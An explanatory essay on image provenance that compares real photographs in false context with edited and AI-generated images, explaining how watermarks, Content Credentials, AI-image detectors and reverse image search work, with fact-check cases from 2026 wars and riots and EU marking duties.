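# AI-image provenance and the problem of real photographs in false context

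## False-context photographs, AI-generated images and what provenance means

Image provenance is the record of where a picture came from and how it has changed. Companies and regulators now put a great deal of work into one part of that record, whether an AI model made the picture. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all attach signed origin data to the images their models produce, according to the news industry's technical standards body (IPTC, 2026). The European Union's code of practice on AI-generated content recommends a watermark alongside such data.

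A photograph can also mislead without any use of AI, as when someone posts a genuine, unaltered picture of one fire with a caption saying it shows another. This raises the question of how to divide effort among marking AI-generated images, certifying what cameras record, and tracing where existing photographs come from. The division matters because work on one problem helps little with the others. Even a perfect watermark detector is no help with a picture that never had a watermark, and a fact checker who is good at tracing old news photographs can't use that skill on an image with no earlier published version.

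Debris from the floods that struck Nepal on 26 August 2026 reached the valley floor at about 8:30 a.m. Borkotoky (2026) writes in *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* that the first misattributed video was online by lunchtime. Two days later, fact checkers were dealing with AI-generated pictures of the same flood.

### Three kinds of misleading image

A *false-context image* is a real photograph presented with a false claim about what, when, where or whom it shows. Researchers also use the terms "out-of-context", "miscaptioned" and "context manipulation". For example, a genuine photograph circulated as showing a person falling from the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, but Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) places it at an office fire in Lahore, Pakistan, on 9 May 2013.

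An *edited image* is a real photograph whose content someone has altered, with any tool, in a way that supports a false claim. A picture of Alice Weidel, leader of the German far-right party AfD, seemed to show a microphone casting a moustache-shaped shadow on her upper lip. Another Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026) points to the original from 2016, which has the microphone but no shadow.

An *AI-generated image* is one made wholly or largely by a generative model. After the Nepal floods, a Facebook account posted before-and-after pictures of a town. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found a watermark in each, showing that both came from OpenAI's tools.

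### How researchers sort misleading images

"False context" is one of seven types in a list that First Draft, a nonprofit that trained journalists in verification, published in February 2017 to discourage use of the phrase "fake news". In First Draft's *Understanding Information Disorder*, Claire Wardle, who led the organization's research, describes the types as a spectrum: satire or parody, false connection (a headline that the story does not support), misleading content (selective quotation, massaged statistics), false context (genuine material in a false frame), imposter content (someone else's logo or byline), manipulated content (altered genuine material) and fabricated content (entirely false). The list covers articles, websites and audio as well as pictures. Three types matter here for images: false context, manipulated content and fabricated content, which includes most AI-generated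 images.

Wardle's examples show that a caption can mislead even when very little of it is wrong. After the attack on Westminster Bridge in London in 2017, an account that was part of a Russian disinformation campaign posted a photograph of a Muslim woman walking past a victim and implied that she did not care. The place, the day and the woman were all as described. She later said that she was traumatised, was on the phone to a loved one, and had looked away out of respect. Another example, a photograph of a child in a cage, came from a protest that activists had staged at Dallas City Hall two days earlier, but the man who shared it didn't know that. "False context" therefore describes how a picture has been presented, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

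Paris and Donovan (2019), in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, classify fakes by technique. They define a deepfake as a video altered with machine learning to "hybridize or generate human bodies and faces". A cheap fake uses cheaper, more accessible software, or none at all. Examples include Photoshopped images, lookalikes, slowed or sped-up footage, and footage of one event relabelled as another. They place these techniques on a spectrum from the most technically sophisticated, which few people can use, to the simplest, such as relabelling, which almost anyone can use. In one of their cases, manipulators misrepresented when a video was filmed and what it showed to support false claims of child kidnapping in rural India, and the claims motivated violence. Forensic tools can detect little in such a case because there are "no pixels out of order".

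Unlike in 2019, the sophistication of a technique is now little guide to who can use it. Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) point out in *AMMEBA* that generative tools once limited to AI researchers are now free to anyone with internet access. The remark about pixels has held up better.

Dufour and colleagues, who classified images from a large collection of fact checks, build their main division on it. A *content manipulation* changes or synthesises the pixels so that the picture depicts something different, in support of the false claim. A *context manipulation* supplies false details about the picture, which is often untouched. (They keep a separate class for images that are really just text.) Within context manipulation they distinguish five subtypes:

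- date or time: the claim misstates when someone made the image;
- location: the claim misstates where;
- identity: the claim misnames a person or object in the scene;
- circumstance: the claim misdescribes what is going on, for instance by calling a celebration a riot;
- atypical: the claim leaves out necessary context or misstates who created the image, for instance by passing off fan art as a genuine still from a popular franchise.

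One caption can be false in several of these ways. The Lahore photograph's caption gave the wrong date and place. A picture of the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore circulated as a hotel in Nakuru, Kenya, so both the building and the country were wrong. The Westminster Bridge photograph's caption was wrong only about the circumstances, which makes it the hardest of these to refute with a record of time and place.

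Where the lines between these categories are drawn affects what later counts measure. A cosmetically retouched photograph counts as an edited image only if the change supports the false claim. A false caption typed across a photograph counts as false context, because no viewer would take the lettering for part of the original scene. If a satirist doctors a picture and someone else reposts it as news, Dufour and colleagues treat the missing satirical context as the main manipulation. They also class any image that AI made "in whole or in part" as an AI image, so they would include a real street scene with one AI-drawn figure, which the definitions given earlier class as an edited image.

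### What four common tools look for

A *watermark* is a signal in the image itself, usually invisible, which a matching detector can read. The main example is SynthID, from Google DeepMind, which OpenAI now uses too. Because the signal is in the pixels, it can survive some of the cropping and compression that happen online. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the help page for the check in its Gemini app, explains that a mark means Google's AI created or edited all or part of the image, but that if there is no mark, another company's model may still have done so.

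*Content Credentials* are signed metadata about a file's origin and edits, in a format set by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. As IPTC stresses, software that reads them extracts the information the maker or publisher put there and checks whether anyone has tampered with the file since. It does not examine the picture for signs of AI. Cameras, phones and image generators can all sign files, and credentials added when a photograph is taken are called *capture credentials*. Signing is optional, and many platforms strip the metadata.

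An *AI-image detector* is a classifier that has no mark to read and guesses from the pixels alone how likely it is that AI made an image. For two supposed photographs of the singer Sam Smith, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reports a score of 99.9% for AI generation. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, consider such detectors generally less reliable than provenance methods, though they are not neutral, since they built a competing watermark. They are right, however, that a detector can correctly identify a picture as AI-made without identifying its specific source.

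*Reverse image search* takes an image and returns earlier copies of it on the web. A person then has to compare the copies' dates and captions and draw the conclusion, which is sometimes very easy (a copy from 2013 cannot show a flood in 2026). For an edited picture, the search may turn up the version from before the edit. Dufour and colleagues note that an AI-generated picture has no such original, and they warn that search may be less useful for images with a lot of text or diagrams.

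"Provenance" has two meanings among these tools. For C2PA, it means facts about a file's history that the camera or software records at the time and sends with the file. Dufour and colleagues use "provenance recovery" to describe a fact checker's search for an earlier copy, perhaps years later. A C2PA record can be complete and accurate even when the image's caption is false. C2PA acknowledges this in its explainer: "provenance information alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true". Recovery has an advantage here because the earlier copy often has its own caption, which the fact checker can compare with the new one.

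### "Not AI" and "true as captioned"

Here is what each tool would ordinarily report for each kind of image, assuming it works as intended.

| Kind of image | Watermark detector | Content Credentials reader | AI-image detector | Reverse image search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-context photograph | No mark found | Usually nothing; with capture credentials, a valid record of a real photograph | Probably not AI | Earlier copies, often with the original date and place |
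| Edited image | No mark, unless an AI tool that adds marks made the edit | An edit history if the software kept one; a failed check if someone altered a signed file without updating the record; often nothing | Uncertain, and dependent on the tool and size of the edit | The unedited original, if it is online |
| AI-generated image | Mark found, if the generator adds one and it has survived | The name of the generator, if the metadata has survived | Probably AI | No original, at most other copies of the same picture |

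For the Lahore photograph in the top row, the watermark detector would find no mark, the credentials reader would have nothing to read, and the AI-image detector should return a low score. These results would correctly indicate that AI didn't make the picture, but they wouldn't show whether it depicts the World Trade Center. Someone who saw three clean results might well become more confident in the caption anyway. Only the search bears on the caption. Capture credentials could also help if they included a date and place and had stayed with the file, but a "valid" result without those details would be true of the photograph without helping to check the claim.

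The reverse mistake is also possible. A photographer who uses an AI tool to tidy the background of a picture may trigger a watermark detector, although the event happened just as the caption says. Google's positive result allows for this by covering editing as well as creation. The detector may also sometimes be wrong. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector reported that AI had "made or edited" five images shared by politicians. Those who posted the images denied this, and Google updated the detector after the investigation. Whatever the explanation in each case, detecting AI use would not have settled what the five pictures showed.

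A "not detected" result from OpenAI's image checker does not establish that an image was made without AI. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, says to treat the result as an absence of evidence, because someone may have stripped the metadata, compression may have degraded the watermark, or the image may come from an older model or another company. The checker looks only for OpenAI's marks, so a press photograph with valid credentials from its camera would come back "not detected", although the response can still name the issuer of those credentials. Concluding from a "not detected" result that a photograph is true as captioned requires one inference about how it was made and another about what it shows, and the tool alone supports neither. OpenAI's public help page says that a result does not confirm that content is accurate or "presented in the correct context".

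People who accept all of this still disagree about where the effort should go. Some start from the point that Nieman Lab's *Who needs deepfakes?* makes about recycled photographs, and give priority to helping people find out what a picture originally showed. Supporters of marking AI images, including OpenAI in *Advancing content provenance*, want anyone to be able to check whether AI generated a picture by looking for marks from the generator. Supporters of provenance in the camera want genuine photographs to carry a signed history from the moment of capture, as in C2PA's example of a photojournalist whose camera, editing software and newsroom all add to the same record.

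## The case for putting context before origin

The argument for starting with context is older than today's image generators. Lisa Fazio, a Vanderbilt University cognitive psychologist who studies how people learn true and false information, made it in *Out-of-context photos are a powerful low-tech form of misinformation* (2020). She wrote that people may think of deepfakes first, but most of the visual misinformation they see is much simpler, often an old photograph or video presented as evidence of something recent. One of her examples is a picture of a ransacked grocery store that Turning Point USA, a conservative group, posted with a caption blaming socialism. The picture was taken in Japan after the 2011 earthquake. Another is a set of pictures of litter that climate protesters had supposedly left in London's Hyde Park in 2019. Some showed Mumbai, and others came from a different event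 in the park.

Fazio's remedies all help people find out what a picture originally showed. She describes a prototype from the News Provenance Project, a collaboration between The New York Times and IBM, for labelling photographs with their age, location and original publisher. She suggests that social media companies could show when a photograph first appeared on their platforms, and that until they do, readers should use reverse image search. She accepts the value of provenance but, unlike the supporters of AI marks, thinks it is more important for viewers to know when and where a picture comes from than whether AI made it.

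Paris and Donovan reach a similar position from the history of audiovisual evidence. They argue that successful deception has never required advanced technology, so an exclusively technological response won't be enough. "Media requires social work for it to be considered as evidence," they write, meaning that a picture proves something only once people have established what it shows and others accept their account. They also worry that if only a few experts can say what counts as real, people with less power will be more exposed to harm. That concern applies to a fact-checking desk as much as to a company with a watermark detector.

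Fact checkers come to this view through their daily work. Early in the 2026 Iran war, Marisha Goldhamer, who heads digital investigations for North America at the news agency AFP, gave examples of what was circulating (CP24, 2026). An explosion at an "Israeli nuclear facility" was footage from Ukraine in 2017, and a "strike on Tel Aviv" was a Chinese chemical warehouse exploding in 2015. Axios' *Ukraine misinformation spreads as users share videos out of context* (2022) quotes the researcher Rachel Moran's observation that people who post such things are often well-meaning and trying to make sense of a confusing situation. Such people have little reason to generate a picture, but may easily pass on one that seems to fit.

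### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Most misleading images are real photographs in false context. (This is an empirical claim.)
2. In a false-context photograph, the falsehood lies in the caption. (This is true by definition.)
3. So no test of the file alone, whether for AI origin or for tampering, can find the falsehood. (This follows logically from step 2.)
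4. So work on AI origin leaves most of the problem untouched. (This follows only if step 1 is true and if counting images is the right way to measure the problem.)

The first step in the argument has to be a claim about unaltered photographs. People often state it more loosely, as "most misleading images are real photographs", but an edited image also began as a real photograph, and a forensic test can sometimes find the edit.

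Out-of-context media could also be the most common kind of visual misinformation without making up most of it. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) cites data from 49 fact-checking organisations in which out-of-context media is the largest category, ahead of manipulated images and AI-generated images counted separately. If the shares were, hypothetically, 40% false context, 30% edited and 30% AI-generated, marks on AI images could reach at most 30% of the problem, so the conclusion about AI origin would still hold. But most misleading images would then involve editing or AI generation, and the case for putting context first would be weaker.

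The logical step is the strongest part of the argument. If one photograph is given two captions, one true and one false, a watermark detector receives the same file both times and must return the same result. The same is true of an AI-image detector or a forensic test for editing. Better engineering can't change this, because the information that separates the two cases isn't in the file. Jaidka and colleagues likewise place the deception entirely in the "mismatch between an authentic image and the claim attached to it".

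The contents of a picture can still help readers spot a false caption. For example, Jaidka and colleagues' test items include a photograph of Singapore's president with Volodymyr Zelensky, captioned as a meeting with the prime minister of New Zealand. Anyone who recognises Zelensky can reject the caption without leaving the page. They do so by comparing the picture with the caption, which a test of AI origin never does. Software can also attempt this comparison, with results covered in a later section.

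The last step involves a value judgement. If each AI-generated image did far more damage than each recycled photograph, recycled photographs could make up most of the images without being most of the problem. Fazio's examples can't show whether that is the case, since they are about how often false context occurs and how it influences viewers.

### Why a real photograph persuades

A viewer who looks closely at a false-context photograph will find nothing wrong with it, because it is sound evidence of something other than what the caption claims. *Beyond (Mis)Representation*, a study of visuals in COVID-19 misinformation, found that in just over half of the false or misleading items, the picture or video explicitly served as evidence for the claim. Fazio points out that people are used to photojournalism, where a photograph serves as proof that an event happened.

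A picture can also make a claim more believable without providing evidence for it. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment by Newman and colleagues in which participants judged trivia statements, such as one that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. Participants judged statements true more often when they appeared beside a picture of their subject, even though a picture of macadamia nuts contains no information about their evolution. Fazio suggests that a picture helps people recall related information, and that they take this ease of recall as a sign of truth. A picture also makes an event easier to imagine.

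A photograph can also distort what people remember about an event. In another experiment that Fazio describes, people read a news article about a hurricane with a photograph of a village taken either before or after the storm. Those who saw the "after" photograph were more likely to falsely remember deaths and serious injuries. A real photograph of destruction in one war, presented as showing another, could plausibly distort memories of the second war in the same way.

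None of this shows that false context is more persuasive than AI. The experiments compare a picture with no picture, or one photograph with another, so a generated picture of macadamia nuts might work just as well. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) made the more direct comparison. It showed 802 people in Austria a social media post with a video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Each group saw a different version, which was authentic, authentic with a misleading caption, crudely edited, or a deepfake. The three deceptive versions carried the same false message. Viewers rated the deepfake and the crude edit low in credibility, but only these two left them with a false belief. The deepfake also damaged their view of von der Leyen. This counts against the assumption that a real video with a false caption must be the most effective kind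 of deception.

Evidence on whether adding an image makes a false claim more credible is also mixed. Jaidka and colleagues cite earlier work in which a false claim with an image was more credible than the same claim in text, and kept some of that advantage even after a rebuttal. In two experiments with 874 and 733 participants, *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (2025) found that out-of-context video was no more credible than text or still images, but could mislead people when other users endorsed it. This matters outside the laboratory because recycled photographs often come with thousands of likes.

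The stronger arguments for putting context first are that old photographs are easy to reuse and that checks for AI don't catch them. Reusing a photograph takes a search and a new caption. The News Literacy Project's *Detecting tricks of context*, a guide for teachers, similarly says such tricks are popular because they work and are easy. Free image generators have narrowed the gap in effort since Fazio wrote, but an accurate check for AI will still clear an old photograph. If watermarks ever made AI images easy to catch, people who want to deceive could easily go back to old photographs. That is only a prediction, but it gives supporters of this view a reason to expect the problem to outlast good AI detection.

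### A Hezbollah photograph in the Iran war

A case from March 2026 shows how a context check works, from post to verdict. In the days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, an X user posted a photograph of soldiers with their guns drawn. The caption began "JUST IN" and announced that the Lebanese Army and Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese militant group, had "captured multiple towns including Zarit in northern Israel" while Iranian missiles were striking the country. *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026), a guide published on 12 March by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, uses the post as an example. The guide doesn't date this post, but it dates another example to 1 March, a video of the 2015 warehouse explosion in Tianjin, China, which PolitiFact found circulating with the caption "THIS IS TEL AVIV. THANK YOU IRAN!"

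A reverse image search showed that the soldiers' photograph had been online since 2023. That was enough to refute "JUST IN", because a picture published in 2023 can't show an event in 2026, whatever else is in it.

The remaining details came from the agency's own caption. PolitiFact lists the source as a Reuters photograph of Hezbollah members at a military exercise in Aaramta, southern Lebanon, on 21 May 2023, during a media tour for Resistance and Liberation Day. The claim was right only in its reference to Hezbollah. It gave the wrong date and place, and the men were taking part in a drill, not capturing anything.

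Reuters is not the only source for this, because the exercise was a public event. AFP's *Lebanon's Hezbollah carries out mock cross-border raids into Israel* (2023) reported around 200 fighters at Aaramta, about 20 kilometres north of the border, with dozens of journalists present. Axios' *Inside Hezbollah's wargames near the Israeli border* (2023) reported nearly 400 people in attendance, including Hezbollah supporters.

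The AFP report also helps explain why the photograph suited the false claim so well. The fighters were simulating raids into Israel, so the photograph showed a rehearsal of more or less what the post described. Closer inspection would only have made the caption more believable, because these were real Hezbollah fighters with real weapons. Military exercises seem to be a good source of such pictures. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Image claiming to show Hezbollah capture of IDF soldiers in Lebanon* traces another one to Gaza, where Hamas had released it after training exercises in 2018. The post with the false caption had nearly 300,000 views.

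A watermark reader would have found nothing in the Reuters photograph. In *You Can Now Ask Google Gemini Whether an Image is AI-Generated* (2025), a reporter for the photography site PetaPixel tried Google's check on another genuine photograph. Gemini correctly replied that the picture "was not created with Google AI" and added that it couldn't rule out other tools.

Wider coverage wouldn't have changed much for the Hezbollah photograph. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the separate SynthID Detector now also reads marks on content from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow. As more generators join, finding no mark becomes better evidence that a picture isn't AI-generated. Checkers could then have been more confident, correctly, that the photograph wasn't AI-generated, but they would have had no more information about Zarit.

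The trace showed that the photograph was not evidence of a captured town, but it did not settle whether Hezbollah had taken Zarit, because a false picture can accompany a true report. Payne (2026), in *Israeli Channel 13, Al Jazeera Did NOT Confirm Hezbollah Captured*, addressed that kind of question for a similar claim later the same month, that Hezbollah had taken the Israeli city of Kiryat Shmona. The claim cited two broadcasters, and Payne found that neither had reported this.

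### Tracing a photograph by hand

Fact checkers describe much the same procedure, and most of it needs only a web browser.

1. Note exactly what the post claims about the event, place, date and people.
2. Save the image. For a video, take a screenshot of a clear frame, as Goldhamer's team does.
3. Run it through more than one reverse image search. IJNet, a site for journalists, recommends Google Lens and TinEye, which can show who has posted a picture and when.
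4. Look for the earliest copy. For the Iran war, Tuquero's test is whether the footage was online before February 2026.
5. Find a version from a news outlet or agency and read its caption, which will usually give the date and place.
6. Compare that caption with other reports of the same event.
7. Check separately whether the event in the post happened.

The search can be quick and decisive when an old copy exists. Like a watermark check, it is much less informative when it finds nothing. The picture may be new, it may be old but missing from the index, or AI may have made it, in which case there is no original to find.

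The Iran war showed why fact checkers need to compare a caption with other reports even when it comes from a news agency. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that the largest Dutch news agency, ANP, removed roughly 1,000 Iran-related photographs in March 2026, after journalists suspected that AI had generated several images from a supplier called SalamPix. Some of the fakes did appear to be AI-generated, and others had been digitally altered. Pictures of this kind had reached newsrooms across Europe. A fact checker who traced one of them back to an agency and relied on its caption alone would have wrongly concluded that it was real.

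### Whether effort on AI marks is wasted

The SalamPix pictures point to the most immediate reply to the argument, which is that AI marks could still be useful even if false context is the largest category and no AI mark can ever find it. A test for one disease isn't useless because another disease is more common. Its value depends on how well it works on the cases it is for, what it costs, and whether something else would have caught them anyway.

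Provenance marks do help identify AI-generated images. In October 2026 a picture circulated of Clint Eastwood, Sophia Loren and other film stars at a barbecue in Malibu in 1965. Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Clint Eastwood, Sophia Loren And Other Celebrities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's checker found a SynthID mark in it. The fact checker also traced the picture to a Facebook account that specialises in AI-generated nostalgia. Tracing was useful here too, but a search could not find a genuine photograph from 1965 because none existed, and an account's reputation is weaker evidence than a watermark in the image.

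In an even simpler case from Tuquero's guide, some of the pictures of American soldiers supposedly captured by Iran still had the Gemini logo in the corner. So a guide to a single war, published within two weeks of its start, had to cover both kinds of check. Summers (2026), in *Old videos and AI fakes cloud Middle East conflict*, reported the same mixture a day earlier for the Australian news agency AAP.

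Supporters of context reply, with good reason, that even when an image carries a mark, the main question often stays open. One widely shared picture from the war showed an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The pilot seemed to have four fingers on each hand, and AFP's fact checkers found a SynthID mark. Someone who stopped there would have called the event a fabrication. According to AFP's report, carried by Al-Monitor (2026), the scene appears to be genuine, because a video of it had been circulating since 2 March and satellite imagery confirmed the location. Somebody had apparently used AI to enhance a picture of a real event. The fact checkers needed context to interpret this watermark, and the Hezbollah photograph could be assessed without a watermark check.

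This makes checking context the more general skill, which is a better argument for putting it first than the size of the category. It still doesn't show that moving effort from marks to context would help, because the two don't always draw on the same effort. A generator's maker can watermark every image automatically, while someone has to trace each photograph individually, so dropping watermarks wouldn't free up the time needed for tracing. Marks and context compete more directly on platforms, which have limited room beside a post. "No AI detected" and "first published in May 2023" would both have been true of the Hezbollah photograph, but only the date would have warned anyone about the caption.

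## The case for marking AI-generated images

The first argument for marking AI-generated images is that marking them automatically takes less work than tracing them by hand. The largest AI laboratories accept the case for marking, the EU and California have passed laws requiring marks, and many fact checkers already use the tools.

Supporters also point to the growth in AI-generated images, which were rare in fact checks before 2023 and have since increased faster than any other kind, as a later section shows. Tracing works badly on these images because there is no original to find, so the fact checker has to argue from the absence of a genuine source.

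Close inspection isn't a reliable substitute for marking. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 17 radiologists read a mix of real and synthetic X-rays. Before they knew the purpose of the study, only 41% spotted that some of the images came from ChatGPT. Once they knew, they told real from synthetic with 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. These were specialists reading a familiar type of image, and newer generators have appeared since.

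The company that generates a picture knows its origin at the moment of creation, and a mark can pass that knowledge on. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) argues that provenance can also make disinformation campaigns easier to detect and support election integrity, though it offers no measurements of either effect.

### How a watermark works

SynthID consists of two neural networks, which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, calls the encoder and the decoder. The encoder makes tiny changes across the picture, and the decoder looks for them later. The developers train the two together and damage the images between encoding and decoding, so that the decoder learns to find the signal in an imperfect copy.

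A much simpler watermark shows the principle. Suppose a picture consists of 100 patches.

1. A secret key assigns each patch a direction, lighter or darker, at random.
2. The encoder shifts each patch slightly in its direction, by too little for a viewer to notice.
3. Later, a reader with the same key estimates which way each patch leans and counts how many agree with the pattern.
4. If the count reaches a chosen threshold, the reader reports a watermark.

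In an unmarked photograph, patches agree with the pattern only by chance, so the count will usually be close to 50. Suppose each patch in a marked picture still has an 80% chance of agreeing after ordinary compression. The count will then usually be close to 80. Sometimes an unmarked picture will score unusually high or a marked one unusually low, so no threshold avoids both false alarms and misses. If the patches are independent, these invented numbers give the following error rates.

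| Threshold | False alarms per million unmarked images | Misses per million marked images |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 28,400 | about 1 |
| 70 | about 39 | about 6,100 |
| 75 | fewer than 1 | about 87,500 |

The best threshold depends on what share of the images people check are marked. Suppose people check a million images, of which 1% carry the watermark. With a threshold of 60, the reader would report practically all of the 10,000 marked images, but also about 28,000 unmarked ones, so nearly three in four positive results would be wrong. With a threshold of 70, it would miss about 60 marked images and wrongly report about 39 unmarked ones, so more than 99% of positive results would be right.

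A false alarm can discredit a genuine news photograph, so it makes sense to set the threshold high and accept more misses. Damage to the picture makes misses much more common. If heavy editing reduced each patch's chance of agreeing from 80% to 65%, a threshold of 70 would miss more than four in five marked images. The false alarm rate wouldn't change, because it depends only on unmarked pictures. So a positive result from a well-designed watermark is strong evidence, while a negative result is weak evidence.

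SynthID's decoder is far more sophisticated than a count of patches, but someone still has to choose its cut-off. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *Briefing*, report a small trial in which Google's check recognised all ten lightly edited screenshots that Mantzarlis gave it. It did not recognise a student's more heavily altered image. Ten images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the results fit the pattern in the example.

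### How Content Credentials work on a generated image

A watermark holds very little information. Content Credentials can hold much more, in a block of data called a *manifest* that is normally stored inside the image file. The generator builds the manifest in three steps.

1. It writes statements about the image, for instance that an AI model created it, which product did so and when.
2. It calculates a *hash* of the image data, which is a short code that works like a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same code, and finding a different picture with that code is practically impossible.
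3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key that only the company holds. It also attaches a certificate that links the matching public key to the company's name.

A verifier then uses the public key to check the manifest's signature and looks up whether a recognised authority issued the certificate. It also recalculates the image's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. The signature check fails if someone has rewritten the manifest's statements. The hash ties the manifest to one particular file, so the comparison fails if someone has attached OpenAI's manifest to a press photograph, even though the signature is still valid.

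The hash check has no threshold, and false alarms from chance are practically impossible. But any change to the picture makes the check fail. If someone brightens the picture slightly in an ordinary program and saves it with the old manifest, the hash will no longer match. Software that supports the standard can avoid this by adding a new manifest that refers to the old one. A more common problem is that the manifest disappears as people upload and share the file.

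OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that using both methods helps because the metadata provides detail and the watermark can remain when the metadata is gone. A picture editor who receives the original file can read its full history in the metadata, but a fact checker with a fifth-hand copy from Facebook will probably have to rely on the watermark.

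### Two fakes from October 2026

On 14 October 2026 an X user posted a picture of Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, in front of a whiteboard showing a plan involving "SPAIN". The post called it a "leaked photo" and asked X's chatbot, Grok, to explain the "master plan". The post may have been a joke, but someone who saw the picture later could not have told that from the picture alone.

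Lead Stories searched for news reports containing the words "Netanyahu", "whiteboard" and "Spain", and found none from established outlets. That is weak evidence that a supposed leak is fake, because a genuine leaked photograph might well appear on social media before any newspaper wrote about it. The fact checker also ran the picture through OpenAI's verification tool, which found a SynthID watermark showing that the picture was made with OpenAI's tools. Without the watermark, the verdict would have depended on the absence of reports and on how plausible the scene looked.

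The other picture did far more damage. During riots in Paris on 17 October, Dominique Rizet, a police and justice consultant for the French news channel BFMTV, said on air that he had just read police information about an 80-year-old couple. Attackers had supposedly robbed them and left them almost naked in the Place de la République. Rizet hadn't seen this himself, and the broadcast showed no such couple.

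A picture of an elderly couple in their underwear appeared on X the same day. Summers, in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, traces it to an Israeli account whose post placed the scene near the presidential palace. That post had a notice saying the content was AI-generated, but other users shared the picture without one. By 18 October another account had posted it as a photograph of police helping the couple. One post had more than 3 million views by the next day, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026). An Australian man used the picture in a video about the riots, along with an aerial view of Paris on fire that also had a SynthID watermark.

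Lead Stories ran the picture of the couple through Google's detector and OpenAI's, and each found a mark. According to Summers, Google's detector also identified OpenAI as the source, so a SynthID mark can also show whose tools made a picture. The account's owner then told the BBC that the picture was AI-generated, which confirmed the detectors' results. Fact checkers rarely get an admission to compare with a detector's result.

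The case is a good argument for watermarks over visible labels. The first post had a label, which was lost as soon as people copied the picture, but the watermark was still there when the fact checkers obtained a copy. By then, however, millions of people had seen the picture, and nothing in the fact checkers' accounts suggests that the watermark had warned those viewers.

The watermark also couldn't show whether anyone had attacked an elderly couple. Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) found no official reports confirming such an attack, and the Paris prosecutor's office had no information to support the story.

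### Fraud and impersonation

Marking AI-generated images is useful outside social media, in cases that counts of misleading posts leave out. Wu and colleagues describe Chinese press reports from April 2026 on a fake poster announcing an executive's appointment and a forged statement that a company had dissolved. The reporters also tested whether they could replace names, portraits and dates on pictures of identity documents by asking an AI tool in ordinary language. A fake invoice or a picture of a dented car needs to deceive only one person, and it may never appear where a fact checker could find it.

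Marks may work better in insurance than on social media, because an insurer can check every photograph that arrives with a claim, while a viewer scrolling through a feed has little reason to check a picture. In *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (19 May 2026), Google announced an automated detection service for businesses and listed detecting insurance fraud as one of its uses. The service covers output from Google's models and other popular models.

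A positive result is only a reason to look further, because a customer might have used an AI tool to sharpen a photograph of real damage. A negative result doesn't rule out fraud either, since a fraudster who expects a check can choose a generator that adds no mark. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend checking the transaction itself, for example by comparing a payment screenshot with the ledger. This works against every kind of forgery, including those made with ordinary editing software, but it takes more effort than an automatic scan. Scanning first and then investigating the suspicious cases seems sensible.

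Nobody has good figures for how much marking AI-generated images could reduce fraud. Digital forgeries made up 57% of the document fraud that the identity-checking company Entrust caught in the year to August 2024, according to company data cited by Wu and colleagues. That figure doesn't separate forgeries made with AI from those made with other software, and it covers only Entrust's customers.

Marks help a great deal against some kinds of impersonation but hardly help against others. In July 2026 Google's detector helped journalists debunk a hoax photograph of a hospitalised American senator, whose harm depended on people believing it. In June 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had not obtained valid consent for the sexualised deepfakes that people made with Grok. Such a picture can humiliate its subject even if every viewer knows that AI made it. A mark might help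 investigators identify the tool, but proving that the picture is fake doesn't undo the harm.

### Who marks images and who can check them

Google has marked its own output the longest. Its *SynthID Detector* put the total at over 10 billion pieces of content in May 2025, and Kohli and Richardson (2025), in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, put it at 20 billion that November. Google's May 2026 announcement gave a figure of more than 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio. The counts aren't quite comparable, since the first included text and audio, but they support the claim that marking takes few resources. They don't measure misleading images in particular, because nearly all of this output is presumably harmless.

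In the same announcement, Google added the check to Search that day and said the Chrome browser would follow. People had already used it 50 million times in the Gemini app, which also began to read Content Credentials. Free checks are limited to about ten images in 24 hours, according to Google's help page, which is plenty for a curious reader but too few for a fact-checking desk during a war.

On the same day, OpenAI announced that it was adding SynthID to its images under a partnership with Google. Its images had carried Content Credentials since 2024. It also opened a preview of its public verification tool. In July it extended watermarks to audio and let other organisations build the check into their own software. The partnership is notable because the two companies compete. Without a shared watermark, a fact checker would need a separate detector for every laboratory's private one.

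Access widened again on 7 October, when the SynthID Detector, previously open to selected testers, became available to everyone (Romero, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, 2026). Soon afterwards, Apple began adding SynthID marks to pictures from its Image Playground app and to some photographs that people edit with AI (Chawake, *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images*, 2026). But the iPhone can't read these marks (WinFuture, *iOS-Fotos*, 2026), so its owner has to use another company's tool to check a picture.

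### Marking duties in the EU and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop image generators, to mark their output in a form that software can read and detect. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost. The duty doesn't cover tools that only assist with standard editing or leave the content substantially unchanged, so correcting the brightness of a photograph shouldn't require a mark.

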